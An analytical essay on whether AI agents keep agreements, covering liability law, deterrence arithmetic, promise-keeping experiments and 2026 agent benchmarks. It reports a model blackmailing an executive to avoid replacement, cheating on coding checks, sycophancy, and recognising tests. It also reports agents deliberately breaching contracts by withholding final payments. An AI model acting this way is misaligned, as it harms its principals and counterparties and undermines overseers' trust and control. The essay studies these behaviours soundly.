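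The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026, would expose companies that build or run AI agents to civil and criminal liability if the agents hack other systems. But a major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such terms may not fully protect the provider. A New York enforcement official warned that customers might still bring product liability claims over mishandled money, according to Hill's *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (2026).

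### When damages deter a breach

The prospect of paying damages deters a breach only if the expected cost is greater than the gain. If G is the gain from breaking an agreement, p the chance of being held liable and D the damages, a party that cares only about money will break the agreement when

G > pD.

Suppose a supplier can earn an extra 100 by selling promised goods to someone else, but would owe the original customer 300 if a court held it liable. If the chance of liability is 0.2, the expected damages are 60, and the supplier gains 40 on average. If the chance is 0.5, the expected damages are 150, and the supplier loses 50 on average. It breaks even if the chance is one in three.

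If the chance of liability is 0.2, damages would have to exceed 500 to deter the supplier. But courts normally set contract damages to cover the other side's loss, not to make up for breaches that never reach court. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the chance of liability. That chance falls if nobody kept a reliable record of what two agents agreed, or if the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. A company whose agents make thousands of small deals could profit from many breaches that are each too minor for anyone to pursue. McCormack and Hoffman expect class actions over errors repeated across thousands or even millions of transactions, which would raise the chance of liability for all of them at once.

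### Who does the calculation

A shopkeeper who considers breaking a promise works out whether it is worth the damages, makes the decision and pays them. When an agent acts for a company, the agent may send the message that cancels a delivery, but the company pays the damages. The threat of damages can affect what the agent does only if a person acts on it. The developer can train the model differently. The operator, the company running the agent, can change the agent's instructions or restrict it through the harness, for example by blocking the cancellation of a signed order until an employee approves.

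Court orders have the same limitation. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer wants a court to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois through ChatGPT. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* points out that ChatGPT could comply only if OpenAI redesigned it. A judge would have to specify which answers ChatGPT must not give and how to measure whether it complies.

An operator could also put the likely damages in the agent's prompt, though experiments would need to test whether that changes the agent's behaviour. Even an agent that calculated perfectly would recommend breaking the supply agreement above if its instructions were to maximise profit and the chance of liability was 0.2.

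Some breaches are accidental. An agent may miss a deadline, for example, because the harness failed to pass on an earlier promise. The threat of damages can prevent such breaches only by making the operator more careful. Suppose a better record of promises costs 20 per deal and reduces the chance of an accidental breach from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If damages are 300 and the chance of liability after a breach is 50 per cent, the record saves 0.09 × 0.5 × 300 = 13.5 per deal, so a company interested only in money would not pay for it. If liability were certain, the record would save 27 per deal, and the company would pay for it.

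Kolt (2026), in a law review article on agency problems with AI, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make hard-to-interpret decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. The objection is strongest for monitoring, because an operator that cannot tell why its agent breaks agreements may not know what to change. But the operator can limit the agent's spending without understanding the model.

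Liability may also fall on a company that cannot fix the problem. If a provider's terms legally make its customers solely responsible, the customers pay for mistakes caused by the model's training, even though only the provider can retrain it. A customer can still restrict the agent, switch providers or negotiate better terms, but a small business will have little influence over how the next model behaves.

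### Agents of different firms, of one firm, and of the developer

Legal deterrence works best between agents of different firms, because each firm is a legal person that can sue the other, and the rules above determine whose agreement it was. The firms can also agree in advance on what happens when an agent makes a mistake. In 2026 Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for this purpose, though the European Law Institute has not adopted the draft.

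Agents inside one firm have no contract to enforce. If a company's purchasing agent promises its warehouse agent that parts will arrive by Friday, and the parts arrive late, the company cannot sue itself. Economists explain the existence of firms partly by the fact that giving orders inside an organisation is sometimes cheaper than negotiating and policing contracts with outsiders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this idea to agents that hand tasks to one another.

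The company has to make the purchasing agent reliable in other ways, such as checking its work, limiting its permissions or replacing it. Two subsidiaries of one group can sue each other if they are separate companies. A firm that rents an agent may have a claim against the provider. In both cases the contract is between companies, and the agents' promises to each other matter only as evidence of what the companies agreed.

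An agent is in the weakest position when it deals with its own developer. Suppose a developer promises not to retrain an agent if the agent honestly reports the faults in its own work. If the developer breaks the promise, the agent cannot sue, and nobody else has an obvious right to sue on its behalf. The developer doesn't need to sue an agent that breaks a promise, because it can change the agent's weights.

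The developer could make its promise to the agent enforceable by also making it to a legal person. For example, it might sign a contract with an independent trustee to pay a large sum to charity if it retrained the agent. But the agent would learn of the contract only through text, which the developer largely controls, so it might have little reason to treat the promise as more credible than any other.

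### Giving agents legal personality

Some scholars propose giving agents a form of legal personality like a company's, to encourage safe and productive behaviour. An agent could then own money, sign contracts and pay damages itself. Separately, the case for giving AI systems rights would be stronger if they became conscious, but experts disagree about whether they could.

Damages might not influence an agent the way they influence a company. A company responds to damages because people lose money or their jobs when it has to pay. If an agent has its own bank account, there might be nobody behind it who minds losing the money. The loss would change the agent's behaviour only if its training or instructions made its decisions depend on the balance, and that would again be the developer's or operator's choice.

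Giving agents legal personality could weaken deterrence. If an operator gave an agent 50 in assets and the law held only the agent liable, a claimant owed 300 could collect no more than 50. A breach that earned the operator 100 would then be profitable even if liability were certain. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring minimum assets or insurance, or by keeping the operator liable too. Another worry is that agents with property rights could legally accumulate resources and power.

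Fear of such a shield is one motive for the state bans. The sponsor of Ohio's bill told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* replies that the law can already hold several parties responsible, and that a ban could discourage lawmakers from working out who should pay when highly autonomous systems cause harm. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) objects that such laws close the question permanently. This is exaggerated, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, but a ban may still make the question harder to reopen.

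### Training agents to follow the law

Another proposal is to train agents to obey the law even when their principals would profit from breaking it. This would not depend on the principal's fear of damages, and it could work inside a firm, where no other party can sue.

Training agents to follow the law would do more to prevent crimes such as fraud than to prevent broken promises. In common-law countries, breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and the normal remedy is to pay damages. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a contractual duty meant only that you must pay if you do not perform. An agent trained on his view would break an agreement whenever paying was cheaper. A developer that wanted agents to keep their promises would have to train them to do more than the law usually requires.

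The law is also often unclear. Comet's users had authorised it to shop for them, but in May 2026 the appeals court had yet to decide whether it could lawfully do so on Amazon. An agent would be of little use if it refused whenever the law was uncertain, but always choosing the interpretation its principal preferred would offer little protection.

Sycophancy makes the second outcome more likely. The woman in the Nippon case had settled a disability claim and signed a release. When her lawyer refused to reopen the settlement, she asked ChatGPT whether he was gaslighting her, and it agreed he was. According to Nippon's complaint, which a court has yet to test, ChatGPT then drafted a motion to undo the agreement.

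*Designed to Agree* proposes a way to check for this. A tester asks a model to assess the same letter twice, hinting in one version that the user hopes the letter is wrong. If the model's legal assessment is sound, the hint should not affect its conclusion. The tester then changes a fact that should affect the conclusion, for example by stating that the user never signed the release, and checks that it does.

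### Deposits and automatic penalties

Companies could also require each other's agents to post a deposit before dealing. A program would hold the money and pay it to the other side if it detected a breach. The expected penalty would then depend on the chance of detection, which can be much higher than the chance of losing in court. In the supplier's case, a deposit of 120 and a detection rate of 90 per cent would give an expected penalty of 108, more than the gain of 100 from breaching. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the expected penalty would be 96, and the supplier would still gain by breaching.

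The program will also make mistakes. If it wrongly takes the deposit in a share q of honest deals, honesty has an expected cost too, and the deposit B deters a breach only if

(p − q)B > G,

where p is now the chance of detecting a real breach. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.05, a deposit of 120 still works, but barely, since 0.85 × 120 is 102. If q rises to 0.1, it fails.

Automatic penalties therefore suit promises that a program can check, such as a payment due by Friday. A program could not easily check whether an agent had negotiated in good faith. Tomašev and colleagues note that some results, such as mathematical proofs, can be checked automatically, while open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or costly oversight. Deposits also tie up money. A company with 1,000 such deals open at once would have to set aside 120,000, which might exclude smaller firms.

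Deposits would not remove the need for courts either. The code that moves the money may not match the parties' agreement, which would still govern. Common-law courts may refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects, but an automatic system would pay it before a judge could consider it. The party that paid would then have to sue to get the money back, which may be difficult if the payment is irreversible.

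## What holds people to their word without a court, and do models have a counterpart?

Courts and deposits cannot explain most of the promises people keep. A colleague who offers to check your figures by Friday will probably do it, even though she has signed nothing and you would not sue her if she forgot. If whatever makes her keep her word also worked on agents, designers could rely on it where the law doesn't help, such as between agents inside one firm.

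### How companies manage without contract law

Companies can sue one another but seldom do. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller's expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing managers he asked expected to be able to cancel and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept this. Seven interviewees worked for firms that regularly used a type of contract Wisconsin courts would probably not enforce. None of the seven, including three company lawyers who knew the law, thought this mattered.

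Other pressures made up for the lack of legal ones. Sales staff disliked facing angry customers, so they pressed the factory to deliver, and factory staff who failed too often lost their jobs. A salesman and a buyer might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Some customers sent a supplier's top managers a report card on its performance. Companies also wanted repeat orders, and news of poor service spread through trade associations and country clubs.

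Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased. He writes in *Stone Soup Mini-Course* that many later studies of manufacturers and suppliers largely support his article, though he is judging his own work.

If agents took over the ordering, some of these pressures would remain. Missing a deadline could still lose a supplier the customer, whether a person or a program was responsible. But no salesman would dread the customer's phone call, and no buyer would remember a favour from ten years ago. Macaulay's interviews don't show how much each pressure contributed, so we can't tell how much reliability a company would lose without the personal ones. The company might also lose some useful leniency. Several of his businessmen disliked detailed contracts because the other side would then do only what the contract required, and an agent instructed to enforce every clause could have the same effect.

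### Why guilt can make a promise credible

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people make believable promises. In one of his examples, a cook and a manager want to open a restaurant together. The cook could take kickbacks from food suppliers and the manager could take cash from the till, each without the other finding out. If each expects the other to cheat, they will never open the restaurant. A partner who would feel too guilty to cheat is therefore valuable, and he benefits from being that way because people will go into business with him.

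This works only if the partner cannot set his guilt aside when he sees a chance to profit. Other people must also be able to recognise this trait from signs that are hard to fake, such as facial expression and tone of voice. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. Strangers talked for up to half an hour, then each decided privately whether to cooperate or cheat in a game for money and predicted what the others would do. About 26 per cent of the choices were to cheat, but when players predicted that someone would cheat, they were right 57 per cent of the time. They could therefore detect cheating better than chance, though not reliably.

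On Frank's account, guilt holds people to their word because it is hard to switch off, it lasts until the temptation comes, acting against it hurts, and other people can detect it.

### Disappointing others or breaking one's word

People who keep a promise out of guilt might feel guilty about disappointing someone or about breaking their word. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed that the guilt comes from disappointing someone, and tested this with students in California. Player A could take $5 and leave $5 for player B, or trust B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1, an average of $10. Because a roll of 1 also left A with nothing, A could not be sure that B had kept the $14. In some sessions, B could send A a written message before A chose.

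Let τ be how likely B thinks A considers a roll. B then believes that A expects 10τ dollars on average, and B feels guilty in proportion to that amount if A gets nothing. If γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt, B will roll when

14 − 10γτ < 10.

Suppose γ is 0.5. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at 60 per cent, guilt lowers the value of the $14 by 3, to 11, and B keeps the money. If B has promised to roll and now thinks A puts the chance at 90 per cent, guilt lowers the value by 4.5, to 9.5, and B rolls. On this theory, a promise works by changing what B thinks A expects.

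The B players who thought A expected a roll rolled more often, and messages increased both the belief and the rolling. But Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that this doesn't show which caused which. People who intend to keep their word may assume that others expect them to.

To separate the explanations, Vanberg had 192 students in Jena play a similar game for euros. Pairs exchanged messages, and most students promised to roll if they became the one to decide. Vanberg then randomly picked the decider in each pair and switched the partners of half the deciders. Deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised their new partner. The partners did not know about it, so they expected as much from a stranger as from the person who had made the promise.

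Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time when they faced the person they had promised. They rolled 54 per cent of the time when their partner had instead received a promise from another student, although they thought both kinds of partner expected almost the same. Deciders who had made no promise and kept their partner rolled 52 per cent of the time. A decider's own promise to their partner therefore added about 20 percentage points, while another student's promise made almost no difference.

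There is little sign in Vanberg's data that people are kinder to someone just because they have chatted with them. Deciders who had chatted without promising treated their own partners no better than strangers, though this comparison rests on fewer than 200 decisions.

Fear of disapproval from the experimenter doesn't seem to explain promise-keeping either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment with a double-blind procedure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. The wording of a promise matters more. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as they did without any messages. Charness and Dufwenberg's results mainly supported guilt aversion, so people may well want both to avoid guilt and to keep their word. Vanberg's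 experiment still shows that the other side's expectations alone don't explain why people keep promises.

Vanberg's result raises a problem for agents that hand work to one another. Suppose one agent promises a delivery date and another takes over the order the next day. Like Vanberg's deciders after a switch, the second agent can read a promise that somebody else made, and people in that position mostly ignored the promise. A designer could test whether agents do too by giving an agent the same record twice, with the promise labelled once as its own and once as another agent's. If the agent keeps the promise more often when it is labelled as its own, the harness should present inherited promises that way.

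### The psychological contract at work

Employees also hold employers to promises that aren't in any contract. Organisational psychologists call an employee's beliefs about what she and her employer owe each other the psychological contract. She may believe that years of working late have earned her a promotion, though her manager only hinted at one. In 1994 Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau reported a survey of 128 management graduates two years into their jobs. Fifty-five per cent believed their employer had broken such a promise, and these graduates trusted their employers less and were less satisfied than the others.

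Later work by Elizabeth Morrison and Robinson separated breach, the judgment that the employer has failed to deliver, from violation, the anger and sense of betrayal that may follow. An agent could plausibly detect a breach by comparing what its operator promised with what happened. But people withdraw effort or resign because of violation, which gives employers a reason to honour vague promises. An operator who breaks a promise to an agent can delete the record and start a new conversation. If the operator leaves the record in the prompt, the agent may well produce less helpful work, as a resentful employee would, but the operator chooses whether to take that risk.

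### Emotion concepts inside a model

Models contain something that resembles emotion in its effects. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion.

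These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the vector for terror was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. The vectors also affect what the model does. The researchers showed this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

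In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a modest amount of the desperation vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of the calm vector reduced it to zero. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In another test, they asked for code that could pass its checks only by cheating. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when they suppressed desperation and about 70 per cent when they strengthened it.

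Steering the model toward happiness, love or calm also made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. A developer who wanted a warmer agent might therefore get a more sycophantic one.

When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced the model's nervousness, it blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. This is their closest result to one about guilt, and it fits the idea that an uneasy state can restrain a model. They also found a vector for guilt, but their results concern blackmail, cheating on tests and flattery rather than broken promises, so they leave open whether guilt makes a model keep its word. An experimenter could test this by strengthening and weakening the guilt vector in an agent that is deciding whether to honour a deal.

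Emotional wording in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour, without any access to its internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to requests. Mozikov and colleagues told models playing economic games that they were in a particular emotional state. GPT-3.5's choices changed much as people's do, especially in bargaining, while GPT-4 mostly ignored the emotion, though anger sometimes affected it. This explains how a survey could list their study as evidence both for and against human-like emotion. But a model told that it is angry may simply be continuing the story of an angry player. For the same reason, if a model shares its money after being told that it feels guilty, we learn little about whether breaking a promise would produce guilt in it.

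### Whether such a state could bind an agent

People can make excuses for themselves, but they can't simply decide to stop feeling guilty. An operator with access to a model's weights can make nearly that decision for an agent. *Gemotions*, an informal project, repeated Anthropic's method, including the steering, on a Google model that anyone can download. Operators who rent a model usually can't reach its internal activity, but they can rewrite its instructions or start again. The person who would profit from a broken promise therefore controls the emotion that should prevent it. The other party may also have some control, since the vectors respond to what that party writes.

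The emotion vectors also don't last the way a person's guilt does. They mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's sadness vector may fade and return when the text makes it relevant again. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and found no convincing sign of one, though they caution that their method could have missed it. The model can also reactivate an emotion from earlier text, which may be enough for a promise that falls due in the same conversation. Vanberg's students needed to remember their promises for only a few minutes. A promise to deliver next month is different, because a new conversation contains the old one only if the harness supplies it.

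Cost is harder to judge. In the trust game, an experimenter can measure the cost of guilt as the money a player gives up to avoid it, without knowing what the player feels. The experimenter could raise the reward for cheating from $14 to $20 or $50 and see when an agent gives in, but an agent that held out would be giving up its principal's money. Human employees also spend other people's money, though they may lose a bonus or a job if they spend too much. An agent that gives up $4 to keep a promise may be committed to it, or may only be careless with its principal's money.

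Other agents would also find it hard to detect guilt in a model. A model can easily write "I would feel terrible if I let you down", so the sentence is weak evidence of guilt. A lack of emotional language is weak evidence too. When Sofroniew and colleagues added desperation in the coding test, the model cheated more often, but its writing sometimes stayed perfectly composed. Measuring a model's internal activity might reveal more than a human face does, and the researchers suggest monitoring models at work this way. But the other side in a negotiation would need the operator's permission to take these measurements, and some assurance that the operator had not switched models since.

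### Feeling, function and commitment

Sofroniew and colleagues give good evidence that one model has internal states that influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions do. They take no position on whether it feels anything. Even if a model has such states, or feels something, the states may not commit it to anything beyond one conversation, and the researchers found no sign that they persist even throughout one.

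The claim that agents lack emotional binding need only mean that nothing of this kind carries over. A man who woke every morning with no memory of the day before might feel guilt as strongly as anyone, but it would not make him keep yesterday's promise unless somebody told him about it. Even then, he might feel no more attached to it than Vanberg's students did to a stranger's promise. If models turned out to feel guilt, an agent that started afresh each day would be in the same position. A system that felt nothing could still be strongly bound if its memory preserved every promise and its training made it keep them.

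Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, defines promises so that binding hardly matters. Under this definition, a promise is an intention that one agent shares with another. This requires neither intelligent thought nor free will, so even a door handle makes promises. Whoever relies on a promise is responsible for having an alternative if it fails. That is prudent, and some of Macaulay's manufacturers already did it by ordering the same part from two suppliers. But this account leaves out the effect Vanberg measured, in which making a promise changed what the promiser went on to do.

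### Trained dispositions as a substitute for feeling

Training might hold an agent to its word more firmly than feelings hold people to theirs. Developers train their assistants to be honest, and the resulting disposition, whatever it is, is part of the weights, so it is present in every conversation and every copy of the model. Guilt varies from person to person, and 27 per cent of those who made a promise in Vanberg's experiment broke their word to the person they had given it to. A tester can also expose a model to thousands of temptations before anyone relies on it, which nobody can do with a new business partner.

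Some evidence suggests that training can change a model's inclinations without replacing its emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after post-training. The emotion vectors responded in broadly similar ways, and both versions mostly preferred the same activities. But the post-trained version was consistently less willing to choose unsafe or harmful ones, such as helping someone defraud elderly people. However, these were choices between short descriptions, and a model may act differently when it has a task to finish and a reason to cheat. The disposition can also fail. In one coding task, the post-trained model cheated in 30 per cent of runs normally and in every run when steered towards desperation.

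Honesty also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its promises. An honest agent might promise delivery by Friday and mean it. If its principal finds a better customer on Wednesday and tells it to cancel, the agent can tell the first customer the truth and still break the promise. To make the agent keep its word, training would have to make it resist some of its principal's later instructions. Developers would then have to decide which promises an agent may make without its principal's approval, since the principal could otherwise be held to a foolish one.

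To show that a trained disposition binds more firmly than guilt, researchers could run Vanberg's game with people, trained agents and agents without the relevant training, and gradually raise the reward for breaking a promise. The trained agents would have to keep their word at rewards that tempt most people and most untrained agents to break theirs. They would also have to keep it in a new conversation where the promise appears only in a record, when told to maximise profit, and when researchers strengthen the model's desperation vector or weaken its guilt vector. If weakening the guilt vector made them break their promises, the training would be working through something like an emotion and would be just as easy to switch off.

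Operators might welcome such an agent for the same reason that Frank's partner gains from his guilt. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, A does better by trusting B only if the chance that B rolls is above one half. An operator playing as B gets $5 if A knows that its agent cheats, $10 if A knows that its agent keeps promises, and $14 if A trusts an agent that cheats. The operator therefore has a motive to advertise a trustworthy agent and run one that cheats, so A would need evidence from someone other than the operator about which model was running and what instructions it had.

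## Do agents keep agreements that nothing enforces?

Two agents inside one firm cannot take each other to court, and researchers have not yet found any guilt in models that lasts until a promise is due. The agents may still keep their agreements because of their training, their instructions or what they stand to gain. Several studies from 2026 tested whether they do. Their baseline is the game-theoretic prediction of what a party would do if it cared only about its own payoff.

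### When a promise is only talk

Suppose a buyer promises to pay a seller 50 after some goods arrive. Once they arrive, the buyer gains nothing by paying, so a buyer that cares only about money will keep the 50. A seller that foresees this will not ship, whatever the buyer has promised. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk is still useful when both sides want the same thing. If two agents need to save their files in the same format, one can name a format, and the other has no reason to doubt it.

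Repeated dealings can make the buyer's promise worth keeping. Say the seller will stop trading for good after one missed payment, and the trade is worth 10 a round to the buyer. Let δ be the value the buyer puts on the next round relative to this one, so that 10 in the next round counts as 10δ now. A buyer that doesn't pay gains 50 today and loses 10 in every later round. It does better to pay if

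10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 50,

which requires δ to be at least 50/60, or 0.83.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, prove the general condition. Let R be what a party earns in a round when both sides keep the agreement, T what it earns when it alone breaks it, and P what it earns once both have stopped cooperating. Keeping the agreement pays if

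δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the example, T − R is 50 and R − P is 10, so T − P is 60.

We can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round. If δ is 5/6, the buyer can expect five more rounds on average, worth 50 in total, which is exactly what it would gain by not paying.

The proof assumes that the other side notices every breach. If the seller noticed only half of them, δ would have to be at least 50/55, or 0.91. The proof fails if both sides know which round is last. The buyer won't pay in that round, so the seller won't ship. The buyer therefore has no future trade to protect by paying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

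When an agent buys for its principal, the future income belongs to the principal, and the agent has information about that income only if someone has put it in the prompt.

### ContractSim

Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out. The customer has $200 to spend on pizza, pasta and soup. Over the 11 weeks of the contract, the customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals in even weeks, so the last of the six payments falls after the last delivery. In the hardest versions, ingredient prices vary, up to half of an order may fail to arrive, and stored ingredients spoil. Once the contract starts, the two sides cannot talk, renegotiate or get a refund, and nobody penalises a breach.

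The researchers first had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate in every pairing. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, but 15.1 per cent of the contracts were not mutually beneficial, meaning at least one side could expect to do no better than without a deal. Uncertainty caused the problem. In the four easier versions, every pairing reached mutually beneficial contracts on average, but in the hardest version only three of the nine pairings did.

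None of the contracts included a fallback clause, such as one letting the caterer make up a shortfall the following week. When the researchers suggested such clauses, the agents added some, but the contracts became hardly any easier to keep. A simple program that began with high demands and conceded as the deadline approached found better contracts than the models did. The comparison favours the program, because the researchers compared its best contracts from many settings with the models' averages.

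To study breach separately from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts of varying difficulty and gave each one to a fresh agent. They ran 4,860 performance games with several kinds of partner. The most informative partner was an algorithm that kept its side of the contract until the agent broke it, and then stopped. An agent that broke a contract with this partner committed a unilateral breach, meaning that the other side had kept the agreement until then.

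The table shows how often each model did this. The last three columns divide the breaches by apparent cause, which another Claude model judged from the agents' written reasoning and their actions.

| Role and model | Games with a unilateral breach (%) | Deliberate (%) | Poor planning (%) | Misread contract (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: Claude Opus 5 | 27.2 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| Customer: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
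| Customer: GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0 | 94.9 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Caterer: Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 89.3 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Caterer: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1 | 27.6 | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| Caterer: GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9 | 50.0 | 31.8 | 18.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically made the payments that later deliveries depended on, then withheld the last one once it had received all the meals. It complied in 83 per cent of its turns as a customer, about the same rate as making five payments out of six. This behaviour is close to what the theory predicts for a party that cares only about its payoff. A customer that never paid scored 200, its untouched budget, because the caterer delivered nothing. An algorithm that made every payment due while the caterer kept its side of the agreement scored 344 on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 366.

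Breaking contracts did not always increase earnings. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned a little more than the $49 earned by the algorithm that kept its contracts. Gemini earned about $41, which fits the finding that most of its breaches resulted from poor planning.

The agents broke contracts about as often when the researchers made the terms easier to meet, raising a careful caterer's chance of meeting them from 55 to 95 per cent. This is unsurprising for customers, who only had to pay. For caterers, it suggests that hard terms were not the main problem, and the contract-keeping algorithm broke only 2.8 per cent of the same contracts.

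The causes assigned to the breaches are less certain than the breach rates. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and they left out 63 of the 162 breaches GPT-5.6 Sol committed as a customer because there was no usable reasoning to classify. Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what caused a decision, as the debate experiments showed.

Setting the same game in a different business changed the results somewhat. Across three kinds of partner, Claude Opus 5 unilaterally broke the agreement in 32 per cent of the relevant games set in catering and 44 per cent of those set in hotel cleaning, although the numbers used in the two versions of the game differed only in scale.

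The agents responded when others broke agreements. When a partner never did its part, the agents stopped doing theirs in at least 89 per cent of the games where this could happen. Some reacted slowly, and Claude Opus 5 lost an average of almost $20 per game by buying ingredients for a customer that never paid.

### Obedience or lack of conscience

Agents that withheld the last payment may have been obeying their principals, which is a simpler explanation than a lack of conscience. Sajja and colleagues told each customer that its priority was to maximise its own utility, defined as its remaining money plus the value of its meals. They asked it to choose "how much you wish to pay", listed $0 among the permitted payments and mentioned no penalty. An agent that made the last payment was therefore giving away its principal's money for nothing in return.

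The effect of other instructions supports this explanation. In one version, the researchers told agents to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. In another, they told agents that they were in a repeated game and that a breach might cost them future contracts with the same partner. These additions cut the rate of unilateral breach to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. No future contracts actually depended on the agents' behaviour, so merely mentioning them was enough to reduce breaches. The agents may have considered the business they could lose, or they may have taken the mention as a hint to keep the contract.

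Keeping the contract cost the agents money. When they received both additions, customers' scores fell towards the contract-keeping algorithm's, and caterers' profits fell well below the algorithm's. Much of the models' earlier advantage had come from breaking the contract.

Obedience doesn't explain everything, however. Customers that maximised their utility would have withheld the last payment every time, but Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in only 27 per cent of its games as a customer. Its post-training may have made it somewhat reluctant to break agreements, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. Agents that paid in full may also have been obeying the first part of their instructions, which was to "perform the contract".

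The agents may also have treated the exercise as the game it was. A person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest in business, and similarly, an agent that cheats in a simulation might still pay a real caterer.

Sajja and colleagues compared the models with algorithms, not people, so their results don't show that agents break agreements more often than people would. The agents also hadn't negotiated the contracts that the prompt described as theirs. The students in Vanberg's experiment mostly ignored promises that someone else had made, so the agents might have kept more of the contracts if they had negotiated them themselves.

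To compare agents with people directly, researchers could give human employees the same instructions and contracts, with a bonus that depended on their score. If the employees withheld the last payment as often as the agents did, the instructions would explain the breaches better than anything specific to the agents. Another experiment could drop the instruction to maximise utility and have the principal ask only for regular meals at a fair price. If agents still withheld the payment, obedience would be a much weaker explanation.

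Operators have reason to worry either way, because many real instructions resemble those in ContractSim. If a manager asks an agent to get the best value from a supplier, the agent may leave the final invoice unpaid, and the company would be liable for the debt.

Sajja and colleagues argue that keeping an agreement can be rational even in a one-off deal, because nobody will sign with an agent they expect to cheat. Frank makes the same argument about a business partner who would feel guilty about cheating, but their version requires only a plan that the agent will stick to and that others can recognise, not guilt.

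Sajja and colleagues acknowledge that the other side may still sign if it expects a breach small enough to leave it better off than no deal would. Withholding one payment in six could be such a breach. A caterer could protect itself by insisting on payment before the last delivery, but the customer would then risk paying for meals that never arrive.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Agents can avoid this problem if a program carries out their agreement for them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CT-Bench, a board game for two agents. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. They cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it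 has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. On many boards, at least one agent needs chips of the other's colour.

In the basic version, agents promised to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced the promises. They failed to pay 32 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model. These rates include cases where agents had run out of the right chips, so they do not measure dishonesty.

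In another version, agents first negotiated which squares each would supply chips for. A separate model turned their agreement into a structured list, which both agents had to accept. Whenever an agent moved onto a listed square, a program took the chip from the other agent. An agent that could not supply a chip it owed scored zero for the game.

These contracts raised the agents' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games, up from 61 per cent without a contract.

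But when the agreement stayed in ordinary language, both agents reached the goal only 46 per cent of the time. In this version, a model reread the negotiation at each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. The agreements themselves were not much worse, since under both kinds of contract each agent supplied chips for about 1.3 of the other's squares on average, although each needed two. The agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra deals they still needed, and they usually gave the existing contract as their reason.

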